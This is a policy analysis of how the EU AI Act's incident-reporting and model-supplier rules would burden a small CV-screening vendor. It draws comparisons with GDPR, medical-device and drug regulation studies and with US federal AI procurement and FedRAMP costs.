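The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on incident reporting and published only a draft that September. In December it announced further guidelines on the subject for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

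### Who reports, and how fast

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, according to the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The first report may be incomplete. US states set their own deadlines.

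An employer that finds a serious incident must tell the vendor immediately, which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't reply within 24 hours, the employer takes over the vendor's duties, including reporting the incident to the authorities. So a ten-person vendor that wants to handle the report itself needs someone who answers messages at weekends and during holidays.

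The deadline falls to two days for a widespread infringement. One definition covers a breach with common features, by the same operator, that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. A vendor that sells a biased online recruitment tool to employers in France, Spain and Poland could meet that definition, since the tool would have the same fault in each country. It may not qualify, though, because the draft's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, not fair recruitment.

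While it investigates, the company must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft lists software updates, changes to settings and edits to log files as examples. An engineer who finds that an instruction to the model is producing biased scores should save the old version and notify the authorities before rewriting it. The model's supplier could also destroy evidence by updating the model during the investigation, so the company should use a fixed version where its supplier offers one.

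When the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, it moved the dates for the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets the main duties. Article 73 is in a different part, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. It probably won't affect hiring tools in practice until 2 December 2027, because no tool legally counts as high-risk under Annex III before then.

### Noticing an incident at all

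A biased shortlist doesn't trigger an alarm the way a crash does. The company has to look for the problem, which takes at least four things:

- It must record every score with the model version and settings that produced it.
- It should rerun a fixed test regularly, because the model may change. Repeating the $20 name test every week would cost about $1,040 a year.
- It needs a way for employers and applicants to complain, and a person who reads the complaints.
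- It has to compare how often the tool shortlists different groups in real use, which requires data that only the employers or the applicants have.

The comparison in real use puts small vendors at a disadvantage that better paperwork can't fix. A vendor whose 47 customers each upload 300 CVs a year needs about a year to collect the 14,000 CVs required to detect the gap between 20% and 16%. A rival that processes 100 times as many CVs needs four days. The small vendor's tool could therefore discriminate for a year before the vendor had enough data to detect it.

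The rule also gives vendors a reason not to look for incidents. The deadlines run from when somebody becomes aware of an incident, so a company that never compares groups has nothing to report. It would breach its separate duty to monitor the product, but an authority would have to inspect the company to find out.

### Evidence from the model supplier

The company depends on its supplier for some of the evidence it needs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, suppliers must give customers documents covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable use, architecture, input and output formats, data sources and how they selected the data, along with instructions for integrating the model. These documents needn't include tests for discrimination in hiring. Suppliers must give the Commission's AI Office fuller documentation on request, covering the training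 process, computing resources and energy use, but they needn't give it to customers. Suppliers of models that were on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, only four months before the hiring rules start.

The written agreement the Act requires between vendor and supplier should cover what the standard documents lack. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this requirement punishable by a fine, which gives a small vendor a little more leverage over a supplier that won't sign. But the vendor can also be fined if it sells a high-risk tool without an agreement.

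An open-source model partly avoids the problem. The company can run it on its own machines, test it as much as it likes and keep the same version for years. But it may get less documentation, since suppliers of free, open models needn't prepare documents for downstream firms unless the model falls in the "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models. Under the current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, general-purpose models under open licences still require a written agreement, though it is unclear how a company would negotiate one with a developer whose model it downloaded.

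### When fine-tuning makes a vendor a model provider

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as past CVs and recruiters' decisions. A company that changes a model enough becomes the provider of a new model and takes on a model provider's duties. The Act doesn't define how much change is enough, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guideline, the threshold is a modification that uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original.

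If nobody outside the supplier knows how much computation was used to train the original model, the limit for fine-tuning is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per model parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. By that rule, fine-tuning a model of eight billion parameters with three passes over 20,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the lower limit.

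So the ten-person company is very unlikely to become a model provider. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A firm that did reach it would have to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will use them to enforce the Act.

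A much lower threshold matters more. Once the company fine-tunes on any CVs, it has trained a model and can no longer argue that the Act's data rules cover only its test set. Past hiring decisions are risky training data because they may reflect the discrimination the vendor is supposed to prevent.

### Changing supplier

A company that changes supplier needs another written agreement, as well as new tests and a revised file. If it fine-tuned the model through the old supplier's online service, it probably can't take the fine-tuned model with it.

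A switch may also trigger a new conformity assessment, unless the company planned for it in the first one. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, but the argument helps small vendors too. The company could state in advance which tests a replacement model must pass and with what scores. This adds work before launch, when money is shortest, but it makes the first supplier easier to replace.

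Customers can also depend on a small vendor's help. If an employer reconfigures the tool to rank its own staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, Schnurr thinks it has probably made a substantial modification. The employer would then become the provider, and the ten-person company would owe it the same help that a chatbot's maker owes a firm that turns the chatbot into a hiring tool. The opt-out for makers that rule out high-risk use may not cover a tool that was high-risk from the start.

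A model supplier that launches its own hiring tool already holds the model's documentation, needs no agreement with an outside company, and decides when to retire each version. Stricter evidence requirements for the underlying model would therefore strengthen its position against the small vendors that license from it, unless the law also made that evidence easy for those vendors to get.

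## What earlier privacy and product-safety rules did to small firms

The effects of long-standing rules are better evidence than the price of a test or an audit for whether compliance costs would close small firms or deter new ones. Economists have closely studied how firms were affected by the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Like most of the AI Act, the GDPR makes firms keep records, assess risks and report failures, and leaves them to judge whether they comply. Rules on medical devices and drugs are stricter, because makers of new drugs and of all but the simplest devices need an outside body's approval before they can sell.

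### How to measure what a rule did

Suppose European software firms each store 100 terabytes of data before a new law and 105 afterwards, while similar American firms, which the law doesn't cover, go from 100 to 140. Without the law, the European firms would probably have reached 140 too. In that case, the law reduced the amount they stored by 35 terabytes, or 25%, even though their storage still grew.

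Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups followed the same trend in the years before the law. A plain before-and-after comparison has no comparison group, so it mixes the law's effect with the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

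In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a literature review, Johnson (2023) found that most studies of the GDPR, though not all, reported harm to firms. He named uneven compliance and enforcement as key difficulties in this research, along with the lack of a clean comparison group. Such a group is hard to find because the GDPR covers firms anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The law also changed the data that researchers rely on. If visitors refuse to let a website track them, its recorded traffic falls even when just as many people come.

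### Websites dropped their smaller suppliers

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. These vendors usually handle visitors' personal data, so a website that picks a careless one may break the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how websites responded to the law by recording which vendors more than 27,000 popular sites contacted. Their software visited the sites 14 times between late May and early December 2018, using a connection that made it appear to be in France.

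Sites used 14.5 vendors on average just before the GDPR applied and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. Three-quarters of the fall happened within days of the deadline. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. A market with ten firms at 10% each scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

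| Type of vendor | Index before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Critics of regulation often quote the 17%. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, an article from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, cites it with the comment "One week was all it took." The article leaves out the last column, which shows that concentration had returned to almost exactly its old level by the end of the year. Of the four largest categories, only advertising stayed more concentrated.

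The percentages are also a poor guide to the size of the changes. The 17% rise for all vendors was 25 points on a scale that goes up to 10,000. The 5.8% rise for audience measurement was 239 points, more than twice the increase at which American regulators would scrutinise a merger, and it had also disappeared by December.

Johnson and colleagues had no valid comparison group, so they trusted the first week's results more than the later ones. Websites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year before the GDPR. Without the law, the average site would probably have had about 15 vendors by the end of 2018, so there may have been a small lasting loss despite the recovery.

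Website owners were choosing the large vendors themselves. Concentration rose by 20% among sites that used a consent tool and by 17% among sites that didn't. These data don't support the common argument, made by the R Street Institute among others, that Google has an advantage because people consent more readily to a company they know.

Websites seem to have cut vendors out of caution. Sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with many European visitors or none. Johnson and colleagues suspected that this was because the maximum fine depends on a firm's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European customers risked a penalty out of proportion to what it earned from them. The AI Act also ties its largest fines to worldwide turnover, though it sets lower caps for SMEs.

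The caution did not last, probably because regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. Of the 30 national authorities, 21 said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. As late as 2019, Irish and Dutch regulators found that many websites were contacting outside vendors before visitors had consented. The privacy gain faded along with the market concentration.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never came

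*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from mid-2016 to late 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47% after GDPR took effect.

The third of apps that disappeared around the time the law took effect were mostly ones that hardly anybody used, and together they accounted for only about 3.3% of use. A fixed compliance cost should have this effect, because it isn't worth paying to update an app that earns almost nothing.

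The missing new apps matter more. After the GDPR, the number of new apps fell by 47% and use of new apps fell by 45%. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the law would have deterred mainly the failures, and use would have fallen much less than the number of apps. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law had prevented about as many future successes as failures. Their model implies that app users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from the market.

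Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to work with a recent version of Android, and it then began the first large clear-out of outdated apps in the store's ten years. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps more regularly, and the number in its store was about the same in the first and second quarters of 2018.

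Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies but thought the relevant changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also found that 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the GDPR began, compared with 38–50% of apps from Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They took this as a sign that the law had reached developers everywhere. But Google removing apps worldwide would have produced the same pattern, so the exits are poor evidence of the GDPR's effect.

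The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because the rate of new arrivals had also halved by late 2018 in Apple's store, where Google's policies didn't apply. But the decline in both stores began before the law took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argued, or the market may have been filling up. Google also changed how its store recommended apps in 2018, and some developers' downloads dropped suddenly, which could explain part of the fall in the use of new apps.

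In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues also asked 650 German developers about the GDPR. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are direct evidence that the GDPR kept some products off the market, but not of how large the effect was overall. The survey reached only developers who were still in business.

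In the app market, it is also difficult to separate the cost of paperwork from the cost of losing data. Among developers who relied on advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen under the new rules, which made it harder to target advertisements. Giving up because of that lost income is different from giving up because of legal fees, which are a compliance cost. The AI Act would burden the ten-person company mainly through compliance costs, since employers pay for its CV-screening tool and it sells no advertising.

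Privacy improved a little. Before the law, about half of newly launched apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, compared with about 44% afterwards. Most of that fall continued an existing trend, and after allowing for it, Janßen and colleagues found that the law's apparent effect was about two percentage points.

### Profits fell, but sales did not

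Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used company accounts to study the GDPR's effect on 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries outside the EU. They measured exposure as the share of each industry's output in each country that went to EU consumers in 2010, before anyone knew of the law. They then checked whether firms in more exposed industries did worse from 2018 onwards.

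Technology firms with high exposure to the GDPR earned 2.1% less profit, while their sales did not change measurably. The researchers concluded that the regulation raised firms' costs without driving customers away. Across all industries in the sample, they found no significant effect on profits or sales.

The accounts also show that exceptional expenses (those outside a firm's regular business) rose by about a fifth, while operating expenses did not change. That fits a one-off bill for new systems and advice. Wage bills rose by about a tenth, which is hard to reconcile with flat operating expenses, though wage data cover only about a third of the sample. The fall in profits was visible in 2017, when firms were preparing for the law, and was no longer significant from 2019.

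Frey and Presidente also tried to separate the cost of compliance from the cost of more expensive data. Profits fell by 2.2% at firms that bought a lot of software and IT services from the EU, probably because their European suppliers passed on higher costs. After accounting for this, the researchers found that selling to EU consumers still reduced profits by 1.6%, so both costs seem to have mattered.

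Frey and Presidente wrote that smaller companies had borne the main burden, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Firms with fewer staff than their country's average lost about two percentage points more than larger ones. When size was measured by assets, only small firms had a significant loss, and when it was measured by sales, size made no difference. Frey and Presidente warned that their data over-represent large, productive firms. The database covers companies with patents and published accounts, so it includes few ten-person start-ups.

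An earlier version of the study gave much higher figures that are still cited. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that the average affected company had lost 8.1% of its profits and 2.2% of its sales. Frey and Presidente's column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, described results for 61 countries. The published version covers about half as many and finds a significant loss of profits only among technology firms. According to the R Street Institute's article, small IT firms lost 12% of their profits and large ones 4.6%, both well above the published average of 2.1%.

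### Why a quarter less data cost so little

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has the best comparison group. It uses a large cloud provider's records of its customers' data storage and computing. The study covers more than 37,000 firms and compares those that used data centres only in Europe with similar firms that used them only in the United States. The two groups had followed the same path before May 2018. Two years later, the firms using European data centres stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the firms using American ones.

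Demirer and colleagues built a model of how firms combine data and computing, and estimated how much more expensive data would have to become to explain the one-quarter drop in data. The estimated increase was 22% on average. This covers costs that grow with the amount of data, such as keeping it secure, answering customers' requests to see or delete it, and the risk of a penalty after a breach.

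But data account for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, and the combined cost rose by 3.9%. Firms spend little on data and computing compared with wages and equipment, so the effect on total production costs was much smaller.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in variable production cost | Implied share of data in that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% | 2.2% |
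| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% | 0.5% |

Dividing the rise in production cost by the rise in the cost of data suggests that even a software firm spends only about 2% of its variable costs on data. For the ten-person company, with costs of perhaps €1 million a year, an increase of 0.62% would be about €6,200. Across all EU firms in these industries, the increases add up to €18.1 billion a year.

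The study's €6,200 figure leaves out the company's fixed GDPR costs, such as hiring a data protection officer or writing a record of how it uses data. These cost about the same however much data a firm stores, so they don't affect how much it chooses to store. They are also the costs that weigh most on small firms. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data itself rose less for larger firms, so the costs that grow with use favoured them too.

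The study also can't show whether the law kept firms from starting, because its sample includes only firms that had used the provider's services continuously for a year, beginning two years before the GDPR. That excludes companies founded in 2018.

None of the four studies can precisely separate the harm done by the law's strictness from the harm done by its vagueness. The GDPR requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" and leaves each firm to work out what those are. More than a third of the German app developers complained that they didn't know the details. Websites cut vendors at the deadline and added them back when no fines came, which points towards vagueness. If they had faced strict requirements and a real threat of enforcement, they would probably have stayed away from risky vendors. A shortage of assessors can't have been the cause, because nobody needs approval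 before handling personal data.

Enforcement eventually reached small firms. Demirer and colleagues compiled a list of 1,730 fines that authorities had made public, and a quarter of them were below €2,000. Some of the recipients were restaurants and small manufacturers.

### Medical devices and the queue for certificates

A shortage of assessors did cause trouble for medical devices. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company acting as a notified body, had certified the firm's quality system without noticing the silicone. The EU responded with a stricter Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021.

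The regulation demands more clinical evidence from manufacturers and closer supervision of notified bodies, all of which had to apply again for authorisation. It also moved much medical software into a higher risk class. The maker of an app that helped doctors choose a treatment could often certify it alone under the old rules, but now usually needs a notified body to do so.

| What happened | Figure | Where it comes from |
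|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies authorised by January 2023 | 36 | Official |
| Applications they had received by October 2022 | 8,120 | Official |
| Certificates they had issued by then | 1,990 | Official |
| Old certificates due to expire from 2023 to May 2024 | About 21,400 | Official |
| Usual time to get a certificate | 13–18 months, about double the earlier time | Industry survey |
| Manufacturers planning to reduce their range | More than half | Industry survey |
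| Share of products in those ranges that they planned to drop | A third | Industry survey |
| SMEs without access to a notified body | At least 15% | Industry survey |
| Assessors' fees in the first year, for a firm of 100 with one device | Up to €114,000 | One industry expert, before the rules applied |

The official figures come from the European Commission's January 2023 case for postponing the deadlines. The survey figures come from MedTech Europe, a trade association that questioned manufacturers in 2022 while pressing for relief. The survey figures are less reliable because they record plans, and companies that hoped for a delay had a reason to announce withdrawals. Koen Cobbaert's estimate of fees, from the CEPS cost study, leaves out clinical studies, which can cost far more than the assessor.

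By October 2022, notified bodies had issued certificates for only about a quarter of the applications they had received. That pace was too slow to replace the old certificates before they expired. In March 2023 the EU gave existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if manufacturers applied for new certificates in time.

The shortage of assessors was only one cause of the backlog. The Commission also said that many manufacturers had not prepared well enough, and some devices would have had difficulty meeting the new standard of clinical evidence however many assessors there were. A higher standard removes products whose makers can't show that they work, but a queue delays good and bad products alike and most hurts firms that have nothing else to sell while they wait.

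The extension then gave established products an advantage. A device with an old certificate could stay on sale for years under the old rules, as long as its maker didn't significantly change its design or purpose, but a new device needed a new certificate from the start. Incumbents could keep earning while they waited for new certificates, but they also had a reason not to improve their products.

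MedTech Europe's survey doesn't show how many small manufacturers closed. Shorter product lists don't prove that small firms suffered most, since large companies also dropped devices that sold too little to justify the cost. Patients with rare conditions were especially exposed. Balloon catheters for newborns, for example, have very few customers, and heart specialists warned that they might lose them.

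It is still unclear whether devices became safer. Eudamed, the EU's central database on medical devices, was years late. Its first parts became compulsory only in May 2026, and they did not include the one for reporting serious incidents. The new rules may well have kept some dangerous products off the market, but without comparable incident data nobody can weigh that against the loss of useful ones.

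### Drugs and the size of the firm

Before 1962, a company had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency didn't object in time. After the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

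Fewer new drugs appeared in the following years, but that alone doesn't show that the law was responsible, since drug research was becoming harder everywhere. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They attributed most of the difference to the American rules, and estimated that the law had more than doubled the cost of developing a new drug. Britain also introduced a safety review in the 1960s, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the American law.

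In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Thomas found that FDA regulation had devastated the research productivity of the smallest firms and moderately reduced that of larger firms. The larger firms also faced less competition, and the extra sales more than made up for their lost research productivity. They therefore benefited from the regulation overall, as models of raising rivals' costs predict.

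Most of this came from the strictness of the rules. A clinical trial needs enough patients to detect a drug's effect, and that number doesn't depend on the company's size. The rules' vagueness may have added to it at first, because the FDA didn't define an adequate trial until 1970. The agency's reviews also took time, and waiting was harder for a company with a single drug than for one with twenty on sale.

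The rule also had clear benefits. The FDA re-examined drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when it assessed only safety. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, about 30%, ineffective. Doctors and patients had been buying these drugs for decades without being able to tell. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more from the useful drugs that never arrived than they had gained from the removal of useless ones. Economists still disagree about whether the rule did more good than harm.

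### How far each case carries over to AI

The GDPR is the closest match for the ten-person company. Both laws let firms assess themselves, describe many duties in general terms and carry large fines. If employers behave as websites did, some will drop small vendors in the weeks around December 2027, even if those vendors' tools are no worse. The company could lose customers this way even if its paperwork is perfect. It would be more likely to keep them if buyers could quickly check its evidence against a published standard.

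The website study suggests that such a shock might fade within months, but it may last longer for hiring software. A website can add a vendor by inserting a few lines of code. An employer that has moved to a larger vendor is less likely to return because it would have to pay the switching costs again. The websites' recovery also depended on weak enforcement, which would be a poor way to protect small vendors of hiring tools because it would also leave rejected applicants unprotected.

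The figures for apps and data storage carry over less well. Apps are often hobby projects that cost little to start and earn little, so a small cost can eliminate many of them. A company that sells software to employers has contracts and salaried staff, so it is less likely to give up over the same cost. The GDPR also restricted the use of data that many app developers depended on for income, whereas the AI Act's data rules mostly require better data, which costs money but doesn't take away a vendor's revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that total costs barely rose, but they left out the kind of fixed costs that make up most of the company's expected costs under the AI Act.

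The company can assess its own tool at present, so the medical device queue doesn't threaten it. That would change if the Commission used its power to require notified bodies for recruitment systems. A wait of 13 to 18 months would then cost the company €676,000–936,000 in wages at €52,000 a month, nearly as much as a year's sales. Competitors protected by the Act's transitional rule could keep selling during that time. The number of qualified assessors ready when the requirement took effect would therefore matter more to the company than their fees.

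AI products also change more often than medical devices. A manufacturer may sell the same catheter for ten years, whereas a supplier may replace a language model within one. If each replacement counted as a substantial modification, a vendor that needed outside approval could still be waiting for a certificate when its model became obsolete. Small makers of medical AI software already face part of this problem, because many need a notified body's approval under the device rules, whatever the AI Act requires.

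The drug case is the least like the company's situation. No authority requires a vendor to prove in a controlled trial that its hiring tool picks better employees, and a bias test costs a tiny fraction of what a clinical trial does. The drug case is more like proposals to license the most powerful AI models before release. Those would affect only a few developers, whose fixed costs are already so high that even an expensive test might not exclude any of them.

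Small firms did return to drug development. Many biotechnology companies now discover a drug, hire contractors to run the early trials, and sell or license the drug to a large manufacturer that can pay for the later ones. If AI approval became expensive, the ten-person company might similarly survive by selling its tool through a large HR software firm that handled the assurance, but employers would then have one fewer independent vendor to choose from.

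## Government purchasing records and the cost of qualifying to sell

Government purchasing records show which company won each contract, whereas studies of privacy and product-safety rules have to infer from averages what happened to small firms. The US federal government publishes most of its contracts, and it requires many vendors to obtain security approval before an agency can use their products. If the cost of assurance keeps small AI vendors out of a market, the effect should appear in these records.

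These approvals cover cybersecurity, so an assessor would check whether hackers could steal CVs from the ten-person company, not whether its tool ranks older applicants fairly. Federal purchasing can therefore show what it costs a small vendor to prove something to a large buyer, but not whether the buyer gets fairer AI.

### Who wins federal AI contracts

The fullest count of federal AI contracts is in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It covers 1,743 contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions.

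Small firms, many of them near military bases, dominated the study's first edition in 2022. By 2024 larger contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture Federal Services had entered the market, and in the latest data large established vendors hold most of the contract value. Yet 87% of the firms have only one or two contracts. About 34% of the contracts were set-asides, which only small firms may bid for. Denford and colleagues interpreted the large number of small vendors as a sign of a healthy, developing market.

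Most of the value is in one department:

| Buyer | AI contracts | Potential value | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 1,319 | $90.7 billion | $69 million |
| Health and Human Services | 134 | $138 million | $1.0 million |
| NASA | 71 | $45 million | $0.6 million |
| The other 25 agencies | 219 | About $0.9 billion | About $4 million |

So the finding that large vendors hold most of the value comes almost entirely from defence. The ten-person company, with sales of about €1 million a year, might win an average health department contract, but it could not deliver an average defence contract even if certification were free.

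"Potential value" is the most the government could spend if it used every option in a contract. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential value, less than 8%. A few contracts with very high ceilings can make a market look more concentrated when measured by potential value than when measured by committed money.

The keyword search may also overstate small firms' share of contracts, because a small AI specialist's contract will probably mention AI in its description, while a large IT contract that includes some AI may not. But it can understate that share by counting the whole ceiling of a contract that mentions AI in passing. An earlier search by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found 806 contracts that mentioned AI or machine learning, worth $536 million since 2005. CSET warned that this was probably an underestimate.

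The counts for 2024 also contradict each other. The study gives 489 contracts for all agencies in the 2024 edition, but 657 for the Department of Defense alone. The number of contracts has since more than tripled if the first figure is right, or grown by a factor of 2.7 at most if the second is. The growth is large either way, but the newer data cover about 30 months, compared with 20 for the earlier data.

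### Small firms' share of the money

The 34% figure counts contracts rather than dollars. According to GovWin IQ's *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022* (2025), a market report for contractors, small firms won $1.97 billion of the $5.6 billion that agencies awarded in prime AI contracts, meaning those signed directly with the government. The report gives the period as fiscal 2022–23 in one place and 2022–24 in another. It probably covers three years, because the total growth it reports, 34%, matches two years of growth at its annual rate of 16%.

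Small firms' share by value was therefore about 35%, compared with 26–28% of all federal contract spending in recent years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Geography of Small Business Contracts* (2026).

But about $1 billion of the small firms' $1.97 billion came from two programmes that reserve research awards for them. If those awards are left out of both totals, small firms won $0.97 billion of $4.6 billion, or 21%. Small firms do better when agencies pay for AI research than when they buy AI for other purposes. The government-wide figure includes some research awards, so the comparison is rough.

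| What is counted | Small firms' share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI contracts set aside, September 2023 to March 2026 | 34% | Denford and colleagues |
| Value of prime AI contracts, probably fiscal 2022–24 | 35% | GovWin IQ |
| The same, without the reserved research awards | 21% | Calculated from GovWin IQ |
| Value of all federal contracts, recent years | 26–28% | Congressional Research Service |
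| Value of all set-aside contracts, fiscal 2024 | Over 15% | Congressional Research Service |

"Small" also covers companies far bigger than the one with the CV screener. The limit depends on the industry, and in 2023 a custom software firm could count as small with average sales of up to $34 million a year. Not all of these firms make AI. One of the top awards on GovWin IQ's list was $3 million to a small firm for UiPath software licences and maintenance. UiPath is a large listed company, so the small firm was probably a reseller.

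Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026) reports that the number of federal contractors fell 3% in fiscal 2025, with most of the loss among companies with less than $50 million a year in prime contracts. The nearly 95,000 companies in that group won $124 billion, 6% less than the year before and about 15% of an $810 billion market. These figures cover everything the government buys, not only AI.

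### How a cloud service qualifies

A CV screener that recruiters open in a browser is a cloud service, meaning it runs on servers the vendor owns or rents. Federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that have passed the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The White House budget office set up the program in 2011 so that one security assessment would serve every agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, runs it.

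GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the usual route:

1. The vendor finds an agency willing to sponsor it. Beforehand, it can pay an accredited assessor for a readiness report to reassure possible sponsors.
2. The vendor writes a security plan that describes its system and every control that protects it.
3. An accredited assessor tests the service and reports the weaknesses, and the vendor draws up a plan for fixing them.
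4. The sponsoring agency reviews the file and authorises the service for its own use.
5. The FedRAMP office reviews the file and lists the service, so other agencies can rely on the same assessment.

GAO asked 13 providers what this had cost them between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The providers counted different things. One reported $367,000 for the assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million, including staff, contractors, the assessor and infrastructure changes. That is about three years of sales for the ten-person company.

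Quzara, a consultancy that sells FedRAMP support, advises customers to budget $100,000–140,000 a year after approval, more than half of it for the yearly outside assessment. For the ten-person company, that would be at least a tenth of its sales.

Better price data are unlikely to appear soon. The law requires FedRAMP to review what assessments cost, and in January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making vendors report those costs. Its *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026) explains that the program dropped the plan a month later after commenters objected that prices were private business information. Some warned that companies might falsify the numbers.

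### Finding a sponsor

Finding an agency to sponsor them was often harder for vendors than paying for authorisation. Agencies were supposed to use authorised products, but a new vendor needed an agency's sponsorship to become authorised. Sponsoring also cost the agency money. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored, roughly $10 million in three years. At the other extreme, the Small Business Administration estimated $18,000 per service.

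A department that can already buy an authorised product has little reason to spend $380,000 on a start-up's version. Vendors whose staff already work with a department have a much better chance of persuading it to do so. This part of the cost depends on whom the vendor knows, so a cheaper assessor or a better security plan would not reduce it.

In a September 2025 review of its own performance, FedRAMP (2025) described a programme in crisis a year earlier. New vendors lacked sponsors, and those that found one could expect the whole process to take two to three years. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and just over 350 had completed the process in 13 years. Almost every service authorised in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a special government version instead of the commercial product, an arrangement that would require a company of ten to maintain two versions of its software.

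The ten-person company could still earn income from private employers while it waited, so the delay would be less dangerous than the queue for medical device certificates, which could stop a firm from selling at all.

### What the 20x redesign changed

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which removes the need for a sponsor. It also replaces much of the written description with "Key Security Indicators", security measurements that the vendor's own systems can report automatically. For example, a vendor might supply a running check of who has access to its servers instead of a paragraph about how it controls that access.

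The first trial was open to anyone. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, 26 companies sent complete applications between May and August 2025, and staff finished reviewing 13 of them by the end of September. The largest group of applicants sold compliance software. The second trial, from November 2025 to March 2026, was for a higher security level. It was limited to companies that had passed the first trial, AI services on a priority list, and a few kinds of critical tools, and it drew 14 qualifying applications (FedRAMP, 2026). ChatGPT was on the priority list, but a small company's CV screener would probably not have been.

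Entry opened to everyone else in August 2026. FedRAMP (2026) set out the new classes in a July blog post, and Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported how far each had got by early November:

| Class | Nearest old level | Opened | 20x certifications by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Ready", a preliminary status | 3 August 2026 | 7 |
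| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | 12 from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | 1 full (Perplexity), and about 14 from the pilot, including ChatGPT |
| D | High | Planned for early 2027 | None |

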